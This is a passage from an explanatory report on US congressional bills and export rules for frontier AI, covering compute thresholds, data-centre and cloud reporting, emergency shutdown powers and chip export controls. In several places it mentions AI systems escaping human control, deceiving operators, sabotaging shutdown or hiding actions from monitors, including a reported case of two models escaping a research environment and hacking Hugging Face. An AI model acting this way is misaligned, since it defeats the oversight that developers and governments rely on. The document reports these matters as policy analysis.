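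The senators had not decided who should run the system. One option was a committee of several agencies, like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. The others were a new agency, the Commerce Department, and the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long handled nuclear secrets. They asked for comments by 17 May.

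One reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the framework as one of the first legislative efforts to deal directly with extreme risks, but objected that the senators had considered only misuse. A highly capable system that people could not control might cause a catastrophe even if everyone using it meant well.

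The senators did not widen the framework in this direction, and their public case for it narrowed. In April, Romney said that AI brought enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. In his statement introducing the bill in December, he used almost the same sentence but left out the phrase about humanity.

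### S. 5616

Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 December 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an official with national security experience whom the Senate would have to confirm. Eight agencies, including BIS and the National Security Agency, would each lend the Office at least one employee. The bill would authorise $50 million for the Office's work.

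The U.S. Senate bill covers a model only if it meets three conditions. The developer must have used more than 10^26 operations to train it. It must be general-purpose, or designed for biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber work. And people in the United States must be able to use it. For data centres, the bill uses the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Although the bill is mainly about domestic oversight, it defines covered chips by their export control classifications: 3A090 and 4A090, which BIS created in 2022, and two older, broader entries for electronics and computers.

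| Who | When the duty applies | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a covered data centre | As soon as the site reaches the threshold | Report its location and the owner's name |
| Seller of covered chips, or any cloud company | When the customer is a foreign person | Record the customer's name, internet address, real owners and place of use; report customers or sales that could threaten national security |
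| Developer of a covered model | During development and training | Follow federal standards for reducing risk and protecting the weights; report on compliance |
| Anyone who wants to release a covered model | Before release | Run the Office's evaluation and send in the results with written notice |

Some of these definitions are awkward. A model in training usually has no users, so it isn't obvious that a developer's duties during training would apply to it. Lawyers would have had to reconcile this with another clause that counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. The bill also doesn't set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, although Biden's order did and biological weapons were among the sponsors' main concerns. The Commerce Secretary could recommend changes to the definition of a covered model every two years, but only Congress could make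 them.

The cloud rule has no compute threshold, so a cloud company would have to record the details of a foreign customer that rented a single small server. Egan and Heim had wanted a threshold partly to exclude such customers. The rule exempts American customers, however much they rent, and the bill treats any company incorporated in the United States as American. A foreign developer could therefore avoid the checks by renting through an American subsidiary.

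### How the Office would review a model

The Office would have a year to design an evaluation that developers would run on their own models to measure whether a model made chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats more likely. It would first estimate, as a baseline, what a person could do without a frontier model. It would also write standard scoring guides for judging whether the safeguards were good enough. It could not require tests for any other kind of risk.

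After receiving a developer's notice and results, the Office could open a review. It would have 90 days to assess the results and could ask for more material. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks to national security, it could prohibit the release within five days of finishing the review. It would have to explain its decision. The developer could request another review, which the Office would have to complete within 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have 90 days to decide.

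This is weaker than the licence in the April framework, which would have required a developer to wait for permission. Under S. 5616, the Office could choose not to review a model, and the developer could then release it. In their summary, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan), the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval". That phrase isn't in the bill, but the bill would have worked in much the same way, because a model would have been legal to release unless an official acted against it.

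The bill also does not expressly require a developer to wait while a review is under way. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation, and would probably have needed to. Otherwise a developer could publish the weights the day after sending its notice, and a prohibition three months later would achieve very little.

The sponsors also dropped their framework's requirements that developers notify the government before training and that hardware companies report large purchases by Americans. Both requirements would have helped the government find out about a frontier model while the developer could still change its plans.

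### One developer under the bill

Suppose an American company had gone through the whole process after the Office's rules took effect. It uses the same example chips as before, each of which peaks at 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that in practice.

1. The company buys 20,000 chips. They are fast enough to fall under 3A090, so the bill covers them. The seller does not have to record anything, because the buyer is American. Together the chips have a peak speed of 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the data-centre threshold, so the company does not have to report them either.
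2. It needs more computing power and rents 120,000 chips in one data centre. Their peak is 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. The cloud company owns the site and must report its location and its own name. It does not have to tell the Office who is renting the chips.
3. The company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The rented cluster does about 4.8 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run takes 48 days and passes the threshold after 24. The company needs no permission. It has to follow the standards for reducing risk and protecting the weights, and must report on this according to whatever schedule the Office has set.
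4. It runs the Office's evaluation and sends in the results. The Office accepts the notice on 1 March and opens a review, which it must finish by the end of May.
5. If the Office does not prohibit the model, the company can release it to anyone, including as open weights. If it does, the company can improve the safeguards and ask for another review, or appeal.

If the company released the model without the evaluation, it could be fined up to $1 million a day. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of training a model above 10^26 operations at more than $100 million at the time, so the fine would take at least 100 days to match it. A rich company might accept that fine. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model carries a much more serious penalty of up to ten years in prison.

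If the customer in the second step had been a company in Singapore, the cloud provider would have had to record the company's name, internet address, real owners and place of use. With an American customer, the Office might know where the data centre was but not who was training a model there. It could learn about the model from the developer's compliance reports, but the bill sets no deadline for the first one.

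The company could also keep using a prohibited model itself, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. MIRI's objection to the April framework therefore also applies to the bill. If a model escaped its developer's control during training or internal use, the harm would come before any review, and the evaluation would look for such behaviour only where it related to one of the five listed threats. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, was too generous in describing it as a safeguard against both misuse and "misalignment", meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

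### How the bill lapsed

The Senate referred S. 5616 to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after Romney had introduced it. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. He had presented the bill as a starting point for discussion with Congress and the incoming administration, which suggests that he did not expect it to pass in those two weeks.

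It is unclear whether anyone reintroduced the text in the next Congress. Hawley returned to the idea of testing advanced models in September 2025 with a different bipartisan bill, which directed the Energy Secretary to develop a permanent evaluation framework, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

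## What became of domestic compute rules after January 2025?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the federal reporting duties on large training runs and clusters. BIS had proposed to make those reports quarterly but had not yet issued a final rule, so the permanent system never started. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, and a later president could try to use it for the same purpose as long as Congress keeps it in force.

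Part of the plan for cloud companies came from Trump. His Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models, and Trump removed that addition when he revoked the order.

Since January 2025, members of Congress have written several bills on advanced AI inside the United States. Most still use compute to define which models or companies they cover. Hardly any would give the government information about where the chips are, who rents them or what models they are used to train.

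### Tests at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a numerical compute threshold that their earlier framework lacked.

The bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme rather than obtain a licence. The Energy Department would set up the programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. On request, developers would hand over their system's code, training data and weights, and details of how they trained it. The department would offer classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break the system's safeguards, and give each developer a written report.

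These tests would cover much more than the weapons threats in S. 5616. The department would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, endanger critical infrastructure, or seriously harm civil liberties, competition or the labour market. MIRI's objection to the Romney framework would therefore not apply to these tests.

S. 2938 would bar developers from releasing a covered system if they stay out of the testing programme or withhold material, but it sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates fully could release a model that did badly in every test. Under S. 5616, developers would have run the tests themselves, and the government could have prohibited release based on the results. The duty to take part in S. 2938's programme does not depend on release, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a powerful model for its own use. S. 2938 sets a fine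 of at least $1 million a day with no stated maximum, whereas S. 5616 capped the fine for skipping the evaluation at $1 million a day.

The bill would not require companies to report chips, data centres or cloud customers. It addresses compute monitoring only through a plan that the Energy Secretary would have to send to Congress within 360 days. The plan would include proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage", computing inputs and cloud services, and would recommend licensing requirements. The testing programme would also develop options, up to nationalisation, for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds people in most fields and could escape human control. Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore postponed the ideas from 2023. Congress would have to pass another law to put any of them into effect, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed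 it.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the House, the main bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican trained in computer engineering, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also dealt with research funding, education and jobs. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that such a bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it by subject. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

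The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10^26 operations, then adds duties for companies with higher revenue and spending. The June draft's main threshold was $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill sets a much lower revenue threshold but also takes spending into account. It counts both over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

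| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register every year; publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
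| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed independent organisation to assess the company's safety work, with a report at least every six months |

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve weapons, a model carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill would also require companies to assess the models they use only internally, which S. 5616 mostly did not cover.

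A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. A large developer would have to file a registration statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This resembles a training licence, but the Under Secretary would have no general power to refuse a registration. The statement would list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but would not cover its hardware or planned training runs. The only licences in the bill are for organisations that assess very large developers.

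The government's power to stop a training run comes from the emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

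This goes further than S. 5616, which let officials block only a release. But the Secretary would need to know about the danger, and nobody would have to announce a training run in advance. Officials would depend on company reports, public tips and the independent assessors, who would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent risk. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer continue the suspended work. That might include a cloud company that kept supplying chips for the run, which is the closest the bill comes to controlling compute.

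The bill would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as its main targets.

Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the separate bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) later relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of these reported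 changes would restore reporting on chips, data centres or cloud customers.

### Shutdown orders, a ban and an unpublished draft

On the same day in July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow them or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown or hiding its actions from the people monitoring it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists cutting a system's computing power among the possible measures. Inspectors could visit to check that the company had complied.

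This is real control over compute, but it applies only after something has gone wrong, and the company would carry out the order itself. The bill also covers few systems. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, and the company must offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A research model not yet on sale therefore seems to fall outside the bill. That gap is strange given the bill's timing. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, a news report on Lieu's website, notes that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

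The Kill Switch Act would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act. Lieu and Moran's bill would give the emergency power to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed much broader restrictions in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced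 systems, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

That is a deployment licence, and the pause is stricter than any licence the witnesses of 2023 requested. Yet the summary gives no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which fits the sponsors' purpose but leaves the agency to decide, before a training run, whether the resulting system would meet that definition. The summary mentions export controls as one way for the United States to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

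Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a narrower bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks involved the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design AI with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September. Reuters reported that the draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which could be defined by a compute threshold or some other test.

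### Is anything left of compute monitoring?

Biden's order and S. 5616 would both have required reports to the government on where the largest clusters were and required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act contain neither requirement. The difference shows in the example company from the discussion of S. 5616, which trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using 120,000 rented chips for 48 days. Suppose that over three years it has also spent $3 billion on AI development and earned $400 million, and that it pays $2 an hour for each chip.

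- Under S. 2938, it has to join the testing programme. The Energy Department can ask for details of the training and might learn about the chips that way, but the cloud company does not have to report anything.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, it is a large frontier developer. Commerce knows who owns the company and receives its safety reports. The registration statement does not mention the rented data centre.
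- The training run used about 139 million chip-hours, or $278 million of computing, which is well above the limit in the Kill Switch Act. The company still escapes that bill because its model does not earn $500 million a year.

It is therefore fair to say that S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act keep compute in their definitions but omit compute monitoring. Control remains through the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act. These powers are stronger than anything in S. 5616, but they apply to particular models that appear dangerous. Officials would not use them to decide in advance who may assemble a large cluster.

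Another Sanders bill is an exception to this pattern. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. The ban would continue until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers and the environment, and expressly ended the moratorium. Some of the bill's findings are about extinction and superintelligence, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

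The bill measures a data centre by its electricity supply. It covers any site that develops or runs AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. If each of the example chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about seven months. The moratorium could therefore block new sites capable of training at this scale, but companies could still train models of any size in their existing data centres.

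The Energy Department could inspect these sites and would publish quarterly reports on their energy, water, noise, emissions, jobs and finances. This monitoring would mostly be for the benefit of the data centres' neighbours, workers and electricity customers. The energy figures might give a rough idea of how much computing a site could do, but the reports would not have to include what chips it contained, who was renting them or what the renters were training.

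S. 4214 also contains an export control similar in purpose to Suleyman's 2023 proposal. Commerce would have to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those required to end the moratorium. The ban could apply to allies as well as China. The bill connects domestic safety rules with chip exports more directly than any of the others.

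| Measure | How it chooses what to cover | Duties to report chips, data centres or cloud customers | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | More than 10^26 training operations | None; the Energy Department would propose monitoring later | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, 29 September 2025 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 | Use for AI at scale, or electricity supply and equipment | Public data-centre reports, but not on chips, customers or training | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, 25 March 2026 |
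| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 10^26 training operations, then revenue and spending | None | Referred to two House committees, 23 July 2026; Trahan reportedly rewriting it by 1 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | More than $100 million of compute and $500 million in annual revenue | None in published accounts, though inspectors could check shutdown orders | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
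| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capabilities | None in the sponsors' summary | Unveiled September 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Most advanced capabilities, by an unknown test | Unknown | No published text as of 14 September 2026 |

The bills in the table will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

### Does 10^26 still pick out the right models?

With monitoring gone, much depends on how each bill defines the models it covers. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold in S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act, its developer would have no obligations to the government under that bill.

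Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for using compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), largely on practical grounds. Training compute is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check the figure against the chips and time used, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. More compute also tends to produce more capable models, so a high threshold affects only a few companies.

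Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a compute threshold was likely to fail even as a first filter, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger, older ones, and to ways of improving a finished model with little or no further training. She also objected that no model in public use had yet reached 10^26 operations, so the threshold addressed possible future dangers but missed the models already causing harm. If governments wanted thresholds anyway, she preferred that they adjust them as the technology changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

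Like Hooker, Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to make a fixed threshold less effective, and Hooker accepted that compute can matter for performance. They disagree mainly about whether the models that fall below the threshold are dangerous enough to make it a misleading filter.

Algorithmic progress makes this more likely over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued for the 38 months from Biden's order to December 2026, the compute needed would halve 4.75 times, falling by a factor of about 27. A developer could then match a model trained with 2023 methods and 10^26 operations using only about 3.7 × 10^24. On the 30,000 example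 chips, the run would take less than four days instead of 97. At the slower end of the range, it would still need only about 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

This is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how much they could help someone build a weapon. Still, it shows why it is hard to agree on which way the threshold should move, since no single number can serve two different aims for long. A legislature worried about a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as models need less compute to gain that ability, while one that only wants to watch the most advanced companies should raise it, because their training runs keep growing and ordinary models will eventually pass 10^26 as well.

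Reinforcement learning caused a different problem for compute thresholds. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights towards whatever succeeded. It usually comes after the initial training on large amounts of data, and by 2025 it had become a major source of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less total compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had got better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another increase in initial training. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, so the case is better evidence that thresholds occasionally miss capable models than that compute has permanently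 stopped tracking capability.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A company could not stay below 10^26 operations by calling the last stage something other than training. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power a developer used to train the system. That probably includes reinforcement learning, but a developer could dispute it.

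Because all the compute is added together, a small company that slightly adjusts a freely available model already above 10^26 could, on a literal reading, become a frontier developer. The count may also miss important compute when developers use a large model to write training examples for a small one, which then acquires some of the large model's abilities. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly count the compute used to train the large model or produce the examples towards the small model's total.

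A developer can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act counts this compute towards the 10^26 threshold. For a model above the threshold, the FRONTIER Act would require a new report if the developer significantly changed how it deploys the model, which might include adding a much longer reasoning mode. A developer could add the same feature to a model below the threshold without filing a report.

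The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers address the problem of small companies fairly well, since a small company would owe the basic reports but not the audits or yearly registration. Spending is also harder to hide than computing operations, because the act counts money for development, training, modification, security and evaluation. A company that shifted work from initial training to reinforcement learning would still have to count that spending.

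But the tiers apply only to companies that have crossed 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion and reached the frontier with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against its model. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a laboratory with investors but no product could spend $15 billion over three years and earn $40 million. If it trained a model above 10^26, it would be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. It would not even have to publish a model report unless it released the model. The Secretary could issue an emergency order, but officials might not hear about the model in time.

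The adjustment powers do not solve the problem with the threshold either. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose any new definition, including one that does not use compute, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress rarely agrees on AI legislation, so the 10^26 threshold could stay in force long after officials had lost confidence in it.

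The FRONTIER Act allows faster changes to the thresholds, but only upwards. Its Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, taking into account more efficient algorithms and hardware, and could raise them by regulation. This would help if ordinary models began to exceed 10^26. If the thresholds missed dangerous small models, the error that most worried Hooker, officials would have to ask Congress for a lower number.

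The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations, so the amount of computing it allows changes with prices. At $2 an hour for each example chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 useful operations. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy twice as many, and a developer could train a larger model without crossing the threshold. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. To keep the limit at the same number of operations, it would have to lower the dollar figure whenever computing became cheaper, and lower it further to keep up with better algorithms.

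## Which chip-export bills did Congress take up, and how far did they get?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a series of export bills, several of them almost unanimously, while the main domestic bills got no further than referral to a committee. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include three of the export bills in the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. A year earlier, negotiators had removed a similar measure from the previous defence bill.

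### Two House bills in 2024

The first bill, the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315), concerned trained models. Representative Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024. BIS had clear power over chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but its power over models, which a company can send abroad as files, was less certain. The bill would have let BIS require a licence to export certain AI systems. Its working definition, which resembled the one in Biden's order, covered systems that could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, help with cyberattacks, or use deception to evade human control. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3 on 22 May 2024, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

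The reference to human control brought a safety concern into an export bill, but the bill would have addressed that concern only when a model was exported. If a model had deceived its developer's staff, the developer could still have used it in the United States and would have needed permission only to send it to someone abroad.

The 2018 Act does not count remote access as an export, so it does not cover rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152), from Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have let BIS control remote access too. Any restrictions would have come from BIS rules, which could have ranged from identity checks like those Egan and Heim proposed to a complete ban on Chinese customers. The House passed the bill on 9 September 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it, so it lapsed as well.

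### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader measure without waiting for Congress. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and then sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could go on buying with few restrictions.
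- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes still faced almost certain refusal.
- All other countries, among them India, Switzerland and Singapore, could buy up to a fixed national total, with separate and larger allowances for companies that met BIS's security standards.

Each country in the middle group would have been limited to 790 million units of "total processing performance" for the years 2025 to 2027. BIS uses the same unit to classify individual chips. The example chip scores 16,000, so a country could have bought about 49,000 of them. If one developer had run them all in a single cluster at 40% of full speed, it could have completed 10^26 operations in about 59 days. The limit would therefore have allowed a country to host a frontier project, but restricted how many it could host at once.

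BIS also applied export controls to the weights of some models. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries outside the allied group if training had used more than 10^26 operations and the weights were unpublished.

Under Biden's order, companies had to report the training of models above this threshold. Here, they instead needed permission to copy the finished models abroad. An American company could still have served foreign users over the internet from a data centre at home, but it would have needed a licence to put a copy of the weights on a server in Brazil, for instance.

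Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle group. Like Biden's order, the rule ended without a vote in Congress. Of the federal measures discussed so far, it was the last in force that used the 10^26 figure.

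### The GAIN AI Act and the defence bill of 2025

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower measure later in 2025. Their GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. In a shortage, American orders could have taken the whole supply and left nothing for Chinese customers, but the measure would have had little effect if chips became plentiful.

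Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, though it passed as part of the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. On 7 December, negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise bill without the act. Maggie Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg a year later, attributed the removal to lobbying by Nvidia with White House support.

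The White House did not get everything it wanted from those negotiations. MeriTalk reported that the same text also left out a proposal, backed by President Trump, to override state AI laws. Negotiators dropped both disputed AI measures from a bill of more than 3,000 pages that had to pass for other reasons.

### The decision to sell H200s

On 8 December 2025, the day after the compromise text appeared, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25% of the money going to the US government. BIS implemented the decision in January 2026 by changing its rules to review license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

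By 11 May, the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues' account of records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Tencent alone had approval for 150,000. If Tencent connected all of its chips in one cluster, and each performed like the example chip, they could complete 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

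But none of the approved chips had left for China by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments there. The licences show what BIS was willing to allow under its new policy but don't show what Chinese companies received.

Members of both parties responded with bills to limit BIS's discretion. In December 2025, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic Senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have kept the existing restrictions in place for more than two years. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed banning sales of the most advanced chips, including H200s, to countries of concern. Only a third bill, from the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, advanced.

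### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast modelled the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) on the way Congress reviews major foreign arms sales. The committee's version set two performance limits for advanced chips. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower limit, and Congress could stop BIS from granting it. Exports of chips above the higher limit to countries of concern would be temporarily banned, and BIS could not approve them during that time.

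According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, Meeks said the higher tier would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years. H200s would fall in the lower tier. Meeks would have preferred to ban them too, but he accepted a delay and congressional review. Democrats on the committee backed the bill once an amendment added the two-year ban, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the Office of Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove.

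The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted against it and did not explain why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, also a Republican, voted present. He worried that the bill would make Congress a regulator and that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay chip production, so he wanted to move the review to the start.

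The committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment from the Democrat Gabe Amo, which stated that H200 sales to China endangered national security. The amendment would not have blocked any sales, but Republicans who voted for it would have been criticising a decision Trump had just made. The large majority for the bill therefore reflected a narrow agreement between the parties to put the ban on Blackwells into law. Only Democrats on the committee were willing to condemn the sales Trump had approved.

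The power to stop a licence is also weaker than it sounds, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the President could veto. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

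If BIS decided to license 50,000 H200s for a Chinese company under the committee's version, Congress would learn of the licence before it took effect, and members could hold hearings and embarrass the administration. A simple majority in each chamber could pass the resolution but not override a veto. BIS could not license Blackwell chips, however, because the bill itself would forbid their export.

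As Roll Call described this part of the bill, Congress could block a licence, but only BIS could grant one. Some opponents misunderstood this, including the conservative activist Laura Loomer, who warned that a Democratic House could use the bill to "greenlight" sales to China, according to Newsmax. The bill would limit the President's freedom to set chip policy, as its sponsors intended. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post objecting to that limit, which was the stronger argument against the bill.

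### A disputed vote on the Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) on 15 May 2025, the day the diffusion rule would have begun to apply. Republican Senator Tom Cotton led the Senate version. The bill would require exported advanced chips to have safeguards against diversion, such as location checks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, in which votes are not counted, but the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* reported a count of 42 to 0.

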